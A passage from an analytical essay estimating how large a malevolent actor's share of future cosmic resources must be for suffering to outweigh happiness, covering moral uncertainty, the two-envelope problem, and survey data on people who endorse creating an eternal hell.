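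Capped views are timid, in that they can require giving up very large gains in resources to avoid a small risk. In the worked example, benign holders with 1% of resources are already 99.995% of the way to the limit, so on such a view they should refuse an offer of all the remaining resources if it carries a 0.01% risk of losing everything. Someone who finds this refusal as unreasonable as the linear view's gambles has no strong reason to prefer a cap.

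### Limits on each kind of experience

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a cap that depends on variety. An experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist, so a universe full of identical bliss is worth much less than one with many kinds of wonderful experience. The view adds up positive and negative experiences separately and, by default, treats them symmetrically.

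On this view, dolorium is a much less effective way to make the future net negative. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of good experience and 1,000 kinds of bad, all with the same limit, and benign holders get close to the limit for every good kind. A malevolent holder who makes only one kind of agony can cancel at most about a thousandth of the good, however many galaxies he uses. A punisher with fewer galaxies but many different victims could do more harm. The same limits apply to hedonium, so benign holders would also need to produce many kinds of good experience.

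But the view also implies that once enough identical victims exist, creating a trillion more makes the world almost no worse. Forethought concedes that some of the view's implications for very negative worlds are hard to accept, but thinks that any view that avoids extreme gambles has similar implications.

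## How to handle uncertainty about the ratio

The harm ratio r is a product of several inputs, so the uncertainties in those inputs multiply too. If D/H, the moral weight w, and the ratio of the two use efficiencies could each be up to ten times higher or lower than someone's best guess, r could be up to a thousand times higher or lower.

With a range that wide, a best guess can be badly misleading. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and the two sides hold all resources. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 32, which gives a break-even share of 3.1%, so a malevolent share of 1% looks tolerable. But there is a 50% chance that r is 100 or more, in which case a 1% share makes the future net negative. If an all-benign future is worth 1, the totals for the four values of r are 0.98, 0.89, −0.01 and −9.01. Their average is about −1.8, because the loss when r is 1,000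 outweighs the other three totals combined.

Averaging r first gives a mean of 278 and a threshold of 0.36%, while averaging the four thresholds gives 15%. An author could therefore report 0.36%, 3.1% or 15% with the same beliefs about r.

### The two-envelope problem

The answer can depend on the choice of unit even when there are only two possibilities. Suppose D/H is equally likely to be 1 or 100, and all other inputs are equal. If we fix the unit of happiness, hedonium yields 1 per joule in both cases and dolorium yields 1 or 100. The average of D/H is 50.5, and the break-even share is 1.9%. If we fix the unit of suffering instead, dolorium yields 1 per joule in both cases and hedonium yields 1 or 0.01. The average of H/D is 0.505, and the break-even share is 34%, about 17 times higher on the same evidence.

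This problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one without looking inside. The other envelope is equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much. That suggests you should switch, but the same reasoning would then tell you to switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, accepts that the average ratio is 1.25 but argues that the ratio of the averages should guide the choice instead. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, each contains $75 on average, and switching is as likely to lose you $50 as to gain you $50. The average ratio is misleading because its unit, the amount in your envelope, is smaller when switching would gain you money.

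In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes the same reversal in comparisons between species. Suppose we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and we think an elephant is equally likely to count as much as a human or a quarter as much. If we set the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25. If we instead set the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so whichever option we use as the unit, the other looks better.

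### When the uncertainty is about facts

Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if we know what we value and are unsure only about the facts. For the break-even share, the solution is to divide the average of D by the average of H, because the expected total depends on those averages. We therefore need to know how H and D each vary, as well as their ratio. In the table below, H and D are both 1 if the ratio is 1, and each row gives a different reason why the ratio might be 100.

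| H and D if the ratio is 100 | Average D divided by average H | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1, D = 100 | 50.5 | 1.9% |
| H = 0.01, D = 1 | 1.98 | 34% |
| H = 0.1, D = 10 | 10 | 9.1% |
| H = 10, D = 1,000 | 91 | 1.1% |

The first row is for someone who suspects that designed minds can feel far more pain than we imagine. The second is for someone who suspects that good lives need whole minds, so that a joule produces less value than Shulman expects. They give the same odds for D/H but should report different thresholds. In the last row, minds that feel more of everything also have the worse ratio, so the bad case has higher stakes and dominates the average.

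According to Ackermans, averaging ratios is safe when the unit has the same expected size in every scenario. Someone who averages D/H is therefore assuming that H would be about the same whether the ratio is 1 or 100. This assumption fails if pleasure might be only the absence of pain, since H would then be zero. If we give that view a 10% chance and otherwise expect H to equal D, the average of D/H has no finite value. With suffering as the fixed unit, the average of H/D is 0.9 and the break-even share is 47%.

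To say whether H is higher in one scenario than in another, we need a measure that stays the same in both. One proposal from the debate about animals is to use familiar human experience. We know how bad a burn feels whatever the correct theory of consciousness is, so we can hold its badness constant and ask how a chicken's pain compares. This works less well for D/H, because agony and bliss are both human experiences. We could fix the unit of suffering by the badness of a burn or the unit of happiness by the goodness of a wonderful evening, and anyone who is unsure how the two compare still has to choose which to hold constant. Tomasik holds that there is no impartial point of view from which to judge trades between agony and bliss.

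### When the uncertainty is about ethics

If we replace D/H in the example with w, the arithmetic is the same, so a w of 1 or 100 with equal probability gives a threshold of 1.9% or 34%, depending on the unit. But now there may be no fact about which unit to use. The view with the higher w might give suffering a hundred times as much weight as the other view does, or happiness a hundredth as much, and it would rank possible futures the same way in either case.

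The Reducing Suffering essay illustrates this with Jim, who has a pleasant childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of pain. A traditional utilitarian values his happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1. A negative-leaning utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one. If she also values the happiness at 10, she values the suffering at −100, and the average value of Jim's life across the two views is −40.5. If she values the suffering at −1, she values the happiness at 0.1, and the average is about +4. Tomasik concludes that we shouldn't average across moral views in this way, or should at least admit that the scale is arbitrary.

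Points on which two views agree may not provide a common scale either. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both views hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but using the value of saving one life as a shared unit gives different exchange rates for different people. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the drug is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16). For someone aged 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54. Equating the two values makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second (the book gives 18 because it rounds more heavily).

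Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than getting the second for certain. This gives each moral view a precise scale, but no way to compare one view's scale with another's. If we set the value of the all-benign future to 1 on every view, we make happiness the fixed measure, which gives the lower threshold.

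The choice of unit matters most if one of the views is absolute. Suppose someone is 99% confident that w is 1 and 1% confident that happiness has no weight. If we hold the value of happiness fixed, the expected w is infinite and the break-even share is zero. If we hold the value of suffering fixed instead, happiness is worth 1 or 0, and the break-even share is 49.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a similar difficulty with absolute prohibitions. If avoiding a violation always comes first, we have to minimise its probability no matter what else we give up, which the entry calls implausibly fanatical.

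### Ways to combine moral views

One response is to look for classes of moral theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison, as Tarsney proposes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. Two people who value happiness for the same reasons, and disagree only about whether suffering deserves extra weight, could plausibly use happiness as the fixed measure. This does not help with someone who doubts that happiness has any positive value.

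A second response uses only how each view ranks the options. The Borda rule, borrowed from voting theory, gives an option one point for every option it beats under a view, and weights those points by our confidence in that view. Suppose we rank an all-benign future, a mixed future and an empty universe, and are equally confident that w is 1 and that w is 100. The mixed future ties with the empty universe at every malevolent share between 0.99% and 50%, because one view ranks the mixed future second and the empty universe last, and the other view reverses them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the rule for theories that provide only rankings, but reject it when theories also measure how much better one option is than another, because the rule ignores that information.

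Ted Lockhart's proposal keeps the information. It rescales every view so that the best available option has the same value on all of them, as does the worst. But the threshold then depends on which options are available. With the same three futures, and D equal to H, the mixed future ties with the empty universe at a malevolent share of 7%. Adding a universe made entirely of dolorium raises the threshold to 25%, although that universe is not the best option on either view. On the view that w is 100, the extra option widens the gap between the best and worst options, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other futures and gives that view less influence on how they compare.

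MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the fairest way to give each view an equal say is to scale the views so that the values they assign to the options have the same variance, a measure of spread. If the options are futures that differ only in how the two sides divide all the resources, this method also gives a threshold of 25%. Other sets of futures would give other thresholds, so anyone who uses this method has to state which futures they included.

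Some methods avoid comparing sizes of value. For example, a person can follow the view she finds most likely. If she is 51% confident that w is 1 and 49% confident that it is 100, her threshold is 50%, but moving two percentage points of confidence to the second view would lower it to 0.99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who spreads her confidence over many slightly different theories might follow one she thinks is less than 1% likely. The entry also describes philosophers who deny that uncertainty about basic moral principles affects what we ought to do. If they are right, an estimate should use the correct w, but a reader who doesn't know it can't follow that advice.

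Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament in which factions with different values bargain over how to divide resources among their projects. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, likewise treats allocating its money as a choice among several worldviews, some focused on the long-term future and others on people or animals today. Both are sensible ways to make decisions, but neither produces a break-even share. Members of a moral parliament could agree to fund work against cruelty while still disagreeing about whether the future will be net negative.

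The method used to combine moral and factual beliefs can matter more than the beliefs themselves. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) applied several methods for dividing charitable funds to the same set of beliefs. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the money went to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing global catastrophes. Adding a tenth project to the original nine substantially changed the result under the Borda rule. In an article on practical ethics, MacAskill warns against arguing directly from moral uncertainty to particular conclusions, partly because people can reasonably compare moral theories in different ways.

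### The expected total and the chance of a net negative future

Uncertainty about the malevolent share can add a risk of a very bad future without changing the expected total. If r is 100, a malevolent share known to be 0.5% gives a total of 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. A 10% chance of a 5% malevolent share, and otherwise none, gives the same expected total, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.95 − 5) = 0.495. The first future is certain to be good on balance, but the second has a 10% chance of a total of −4.05, about four times as bad as an all-benign future is good.

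The expected total can have the opposite sign from the most likely outcome. With r still at 100, a 60% chance of a 1.2% malevolent share makes the future more likely than not to be net negative, but the expected total is +0.27. A 2% chance that malevolent holders take 60% of resources leaves a 98% chance of an entirely benign future, but the expected total is −0.21.

Someone who maximises expected value would be indifferent between the certain future and the gamble, since both have an expected total of 0.495. A more cautious person might double any negative total, which leaves the certain future at 0.495 but lowers the gamble to 0.09. Davis found that small amounts of risk aversion could dramatically change how his methods divided funds. Caution about bad outcomes is different from giving suffering extra moral weight, because w also applies to the suffering in good futures. Raising w because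 of the risk of a terrible future, and also doubling negative totals, counts the same concern twice.

If r and the malevolent share tend to be high together, multiplying their averages understates the expected harm. This could happen if the movements most able to seize galaxies are also the ones that want unlimited suffering. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10 or 190, and the malevolent share is equally likely to be 0 or 1%. If they are independent, the expected total is 0.495. If the 1% share occurs only when r is 190, the expected total falls to 0.045.

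The probability of a net negative future has one advantage over the expected total because it doesn't depend on whether we measure in units of happiness or suffering. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 100, a malevolent share of 5% makes this probability 50% in either unit. But it can't replace the expected total, because it treats a slightly negative future and a universe of torture alike.

### A procedure for reporting an estimate

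1. State the unit, and say whether the value of happiness, the disvalue of suffering or something else stays fixed across scenarios. For uncertainty about facts, give the reason. For uncertainty about ethics, admit that the choice may be arbitrary.
2. Give a range and rough probabilities for each input, keep D/H separate from w, and note which inputs are likely to be high together.
3. Calculate the break-even share for each scenario before averaging anything.
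4. Report the averaged threshold twice, once with happiness fixed and once with suffering fixed.
5. For any particular malevolent share, give the chance of a net negative future next to the expected total.

If r is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, the malevolent share above which the future is net negative is 50%, 9.1%, 0.99% or 0.1%, respectively. Averaging the total over these four values gives a threshold of 0.36% with happiness fixed and 22% with suffering fixed. A malevolent share of 1% has a 50% chance of making the future net negative. Its expected total is −1.8 if an all-benign future is worth 1, and +0.26 if an all-malevolent future is worth −1. The expected total is positive in both units for malevolent shares below 0.36% and negative in both for shares above 22%.

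## How the break-even share compares with plausible malevolent shares

Whether the future falls above or below the break-even share depends on how much malevolent holders will own. Nobody can observe that share in advance, but there is some evidence about ideological fanatics, a group that partly overlaps with malevolent holders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and co-authors, February 2026) defines them as people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an outgroup and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The overlap is only partial because some fanatics would be satisfied if their enemies disappeared painlessly, and some sadists have no ideology.

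### Fanatics with 1% of the accessible universe

Althaus and his co-authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. They describe a third possibility, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe. Fanatical regimes today can do only limited damage because they control so little, but "merely 1%" of the universe could hold astronomical suffering. The fanatics might also keep starting conflicts with their neighbours. The 1% is an illustration, and the researchers don't estimate how likely such a share is. They warn against trying to disempower fanatics whatever the consequences, since that could cause a war.

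Such a division requires several powers to survive the arrival of advanced AI. History favours this, since no state has ever controlled the whole world, and even the United States after the Cold War could not stop the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. A group that got far enough ahead in AI might become the first to control the world. But several American companies and China are competing, and if progress is gradual, more than one of them could reach similar capabilities before anyone dominates. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that power would be divided among several powers, up from about 50% in 2024. That figure includes divisions in which none of the powers are fanatics.

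A fanatical regime would then have to last. Popular protest has rarely threatened the most extreme regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The regimes in North Korea and Iran, founded in 1948 and 1979, were still in power when the essay appeared. AI could make rebellion even harder through surveillance and propaganda. Radical life extension, or a software copy of the ruler's brain, could let one person rule indefinitely.

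Outsiders might be unable or unwilling to intervene against a malevolent power. North Korea produces only about $30 billion a year, yet it deters far richer countries by threatening enormous damage. Outsiders may also value sovereignty, fear looking intolerant of another culture, or doubt that digital minds can suffer.

The historical cases cover decades, while a permanent division of the universe would have to last for billions of years. The argument therefore depends mostly on what AI and future weapons will make possible. If defence becomes much easier than attack, fanatics would be hard to remove, but they would also find it hard to take their neighbours' galaxies, so their share would stay close to 1%.

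Fanatics also have disadvantages that could keep them from getting even that much. Dogma slows their science, as when Nazi Germany rejected "Jewish physics" and held back its nuclear programme. Rival fanatics tend to hate each other, and talented people leave if they can. These disadvantages build up over time, so they protect the benign majority less if the division of resources becomes permanent soon after advanced AI arrives.

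### A survey about creating hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how many people want others to suffer forever. It analysed only the 1,084 participants (about 35%) who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and answered two key questions reasonably consistently. Those questions asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives and what percentage deserve unbearable pain forever, and anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110% was excluded.

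Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If there is no hell, we should create one where all evil people suffer extremely and without end.
- The world should have a system that inflicts endless, unbearable pain on those who deserve it.
- I would create such a system if I could.

A person might agree with one of these statements without thinking about it, so the researchers looked for people whose other answers matched. They counted participants as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

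| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't be the only reason for these answers, because most people in China are atheists or agnostics and China is in the higher group.

The combined measure lowers the shares considerably. In the American and British samples, 18–20% agreed that we should create hell, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. In Pakistan, 51% agreed, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% gave all three answers. The researchers attribute this drop to inconsistent answers, and perhaps to people who think of hell as a deterrent. Pakistan's sample was also the least reliable, since only 13% of its participants met the inclusion criteria.

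A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. But the rule about percentages may have made the main sample too lenient by removing harsh participants as well as careless ones. For example, it excludes someone who thinks 90% of people deserve happy lives and 25% deserve endless pain, but keeps someone who answers 90% and zero.

Other problems are harder to correct. The questions were abstract, and paid survey respondents may click quickly to express disapproval of evil. The translations may have changed the meaning of some questions. The samples also don't represent whole countries. Among American participants, 39% of those from one recruitment service were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from another, which is much closer to the national figure.

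The researchers hope that most people would never act on these answers. But they point out that a person with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to tell it what he wants, which would take no more effort than answering a survey. This makes the survey more relevant than it would be if people had to arrange the torture themselves.

Agreement with creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. A correlation of 0.25 means that sadism accounts for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Many of those who agree are therefore probably not especially cruel, and may believe that evil people deserve hell. A forecast of the malevolent share that counted only sadists would leave them out.

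### How large the harm ratio would have to be

If everyone else is benign, a malevolent share m makes the future net negative only when r exceeds (1 − m)/m. The table applies this threshold to several figures from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The three regimes are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the only authoritarian states the essay classes as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies.

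The last two columns show the use efficiency that malevolent holders would need if D/H and w are both 1. As before, a u_b of 0.005 stands for ordinary happy lives, and a u_b of 0.1 stands for a tenth of resources turned into hedonium.

| Figure used as the malevolent share | Share | r must exceed | u_m needed if u_b is 0.005 | u_m needed if u_b is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three regimes' part of world GDP | 0.5% | 199 | 0.995 | Impossible |
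| The 1% scenario | 1% | 99 | 0.50 | Impossible |
| Three regimes' part of world population | 2% | 49 | 0.25 | Impossible |
| Fanatics in the population, low estimate | 6% | 16 | 0.08 | Impossible |
| Fanatics in the population, high estimate | 12% | 7.3 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Highest survey result for creating hell | 25% | 3 | 0.015 | 0.3 |

Malevolent holders of 0.5% of resources would have to turn almost everything they own into dolorium to make the future net negative, even if the benign majority used its galaxies very inefficiently. Against that same majority, maximisers with the u_m of 0.75 assumed earlier would make the future net negative with 1% of resources but not with 0.5%. Punishers with a u_m of 0.005 would not do so even with 25%.

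"Impossible" means that u_m would have to be greater than 1. Impossible cases can become possible if suffering takes less energy to produce than happiness or counts for more. If (D/H) × w is 10 instead of 1, the required efficiencies are a tenth as high. Malevolent holders with 1% could then outweigh the more efficient majority, but only with a u_m above 0.99, and holders with 0.5% still could not.

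### Why these shares are not forecasts

The GDP figure measures what people in three countries produce today. It includes the output of farmers and nurses who may hate their government and excludes that of fanatics who live elsewhere. Even an accurate measure of fanatics' current power could soon be out of date, because that power can change quickly. At their peak, communist states contained over a third of humanity. If a forecast had given them the same share of cosmic resources, an r of only about 2 would have been enough for their share to outweigh the rest.

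The essay's population estimate of 500 million to 1 billion fanatics relies mostly on surveys, many of them 10 to 20 years old, and treats support for ideological violence as the best available sign of fanaticism. The estimate for one component, violent ethno-nationalists, ranges from 50 million to 400 million. Many people who support violence also want victory, safety or obedience, and might accept a painless way of getting these things. Those who would accept it would not count as malevolent in the sense that matters here.

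The malevolent share of resources depends on how many people want suffering for its own sake and how much each of them will own. Suppose that 12% of people are fanatics, a tenth of these want suffering for its own sake, and each of that tenth ends up with half the average amount of resources. The malevolent share is then 0.6%, and r has to exceed about 166. If they instead seize ten times the average, their share is 12%, and r only has to exceed about 7.3.

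Fanatics could plausibly end up with more than an equal share, because they have often seized power through coups or revolutions, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but that the outcome would be far worse if they succeeded.

If one group takes everything, the malevolent share will be either 0 or 100%. For a fixed r, a 1% chance of a complete malevolent takeover has the same expected total as a guaranteed malevolent share of 1%, but it carries a small risk of a much worse outcome.

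Owning resources also doesn't guarantee the freedom to use them for cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a future constitution for space should forbid anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on a sentient being against its will. If other powers enforced this rule everywhere, u_m would be close to zero even if malevolent holders owned 12% of everything. If owners had complete sovereignty over their galaxies, only their own wishes and abilities would limit u_m. The same reluctance to intervene that might let a fanatical regime survive could also keep other powers from enforcing the rule.

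### Judgements about whether the future will be good

Several authors have judged the value of the whole future without estimating a malevolent share. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill says he thinks the worst possible future would be more bad than the best would be good, but that the best is much more likely. His reason is that people sometimes bring about good things for their own sake but hardly ever do so with bad things. He concludes that there is reason for optimism about the future's expected value.

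His comparison has the same form as the break-even formula, with probabilities in place of shares. If the worst future is 100 times as bad as the best one is good, the best has to be more than 100 times as likely for the expected total to be positive. The use efficiencies drop out because both futures use resources as effectively as possible. But most possible futures lie between these extremes, where a low u_b can still let a small malevolent share outweigh the benign majority's.

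The survey about hell is some evidence against MacAskill's claim about motives, or at least a reason to word it carefully. Someone who wants to torture the wicked forever thinks that doing so is good, so agents could create terrible things on purpose even if nobody pursued evil as such. A weaker form of the claim may still hold, since far more people probably want happiness than want eternal punishment, and a wish to punish particular people needn't lead to the worst possible future.

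In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) ask the slightly different question of whether efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm in expectation. They don't think the answer is obvious, because a future with humanity could be worse than one without it. As one step, they add up the welfare of the sentient beings alive today and extrapolate it into the future.

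Such a tally is a poor guide to malevolence, because whether it is positive or negative could depend mainly on farmed and wild animals, whose suffering is mostly incidental or natural.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion doesn't by itself imply that the future will be net positive. Preventing extinction could be worthwhile even if humanity's future were bad, provided that something worse, such as a crueller alien civilisation, would otherwise take its place. But someone who supports preventing extinction because humanity's future looks good has to believe that malevolent holders won't outweigh benign ones. If they expect malevolent holders to have a 1% share and benign holders to have the rest, they have to believe that r is below 99.

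Anthony DiGiovanni's reply, *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*, disputes both the ethical premises and the predictions about future civilisations, and concludes that the expected value isn't robustly positive. This is weaker than claiming it is negative, because it only requires that some reasonable assumptions give a different sign. In the formula, different ethical premises would mainly change w, while different predictions would change the shares and the use efficiencies. DiGiovanni therefore thinks reducing the risk of astronomical suffering, or otherwise improving the future's direction, is more promising than preventing extinction.

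Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also wrote a "red team" response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz to look for weaknesses. They set out the main uncertainties and describe why preventing extinction could have negative expected value. Readers can't compare these judgements directly with the required harm ratios, because an author who doesn't expect malevolent holders to own much can still doubt that the future is good, given high incidental suffering or a high w.

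### What exchange rate a person would need

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay on reducing astronomical suffering, Althaus and Gloor say the answer depends partly on how much someone values creating happy beings. For any given future, dividing the amount of happiness by the amount of suffering gives a break-even exchange rate. Someone who gives suffering more weight relative to happiness than that rate would call the future net negative.

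The next table does this for the 1% scenario, with D equal to H and everyone else benign. A person whose w is higher than the number shown judges the future to be net negative.

| Benign side | Malevolent side: punishers (u_m = 0.005) | Malevolent side: maximisers (u_m = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary happy lives (u_b = 0.005) | 99 | 0.66 |
| A tenth as hedonium (u_b = 0.1) | 1,980 | 13 |

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would reject only the future in the top right cell. Someone with a w of 20 would also reject the one below it. Rejecting the future in the top left cell would require a w above 99, far higher than the 1.6 implied by the average answer when Caviola and colleagues asked about feelings of equal intensity. That threshold is close to the ratio of 100 to 1 in the same group's pilot study. Two people could therefore agree about everything malevolent holders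 would own and do, but disagree about whether the future is worth having.

These numbers fall if the benign majority causes suffering too. In the top left cell, if the majority causes one unit of suffering for every 50 units of happiness, the required exchange rate drops from 99 to about 33, and the majority causes two-thirds of the suffering.
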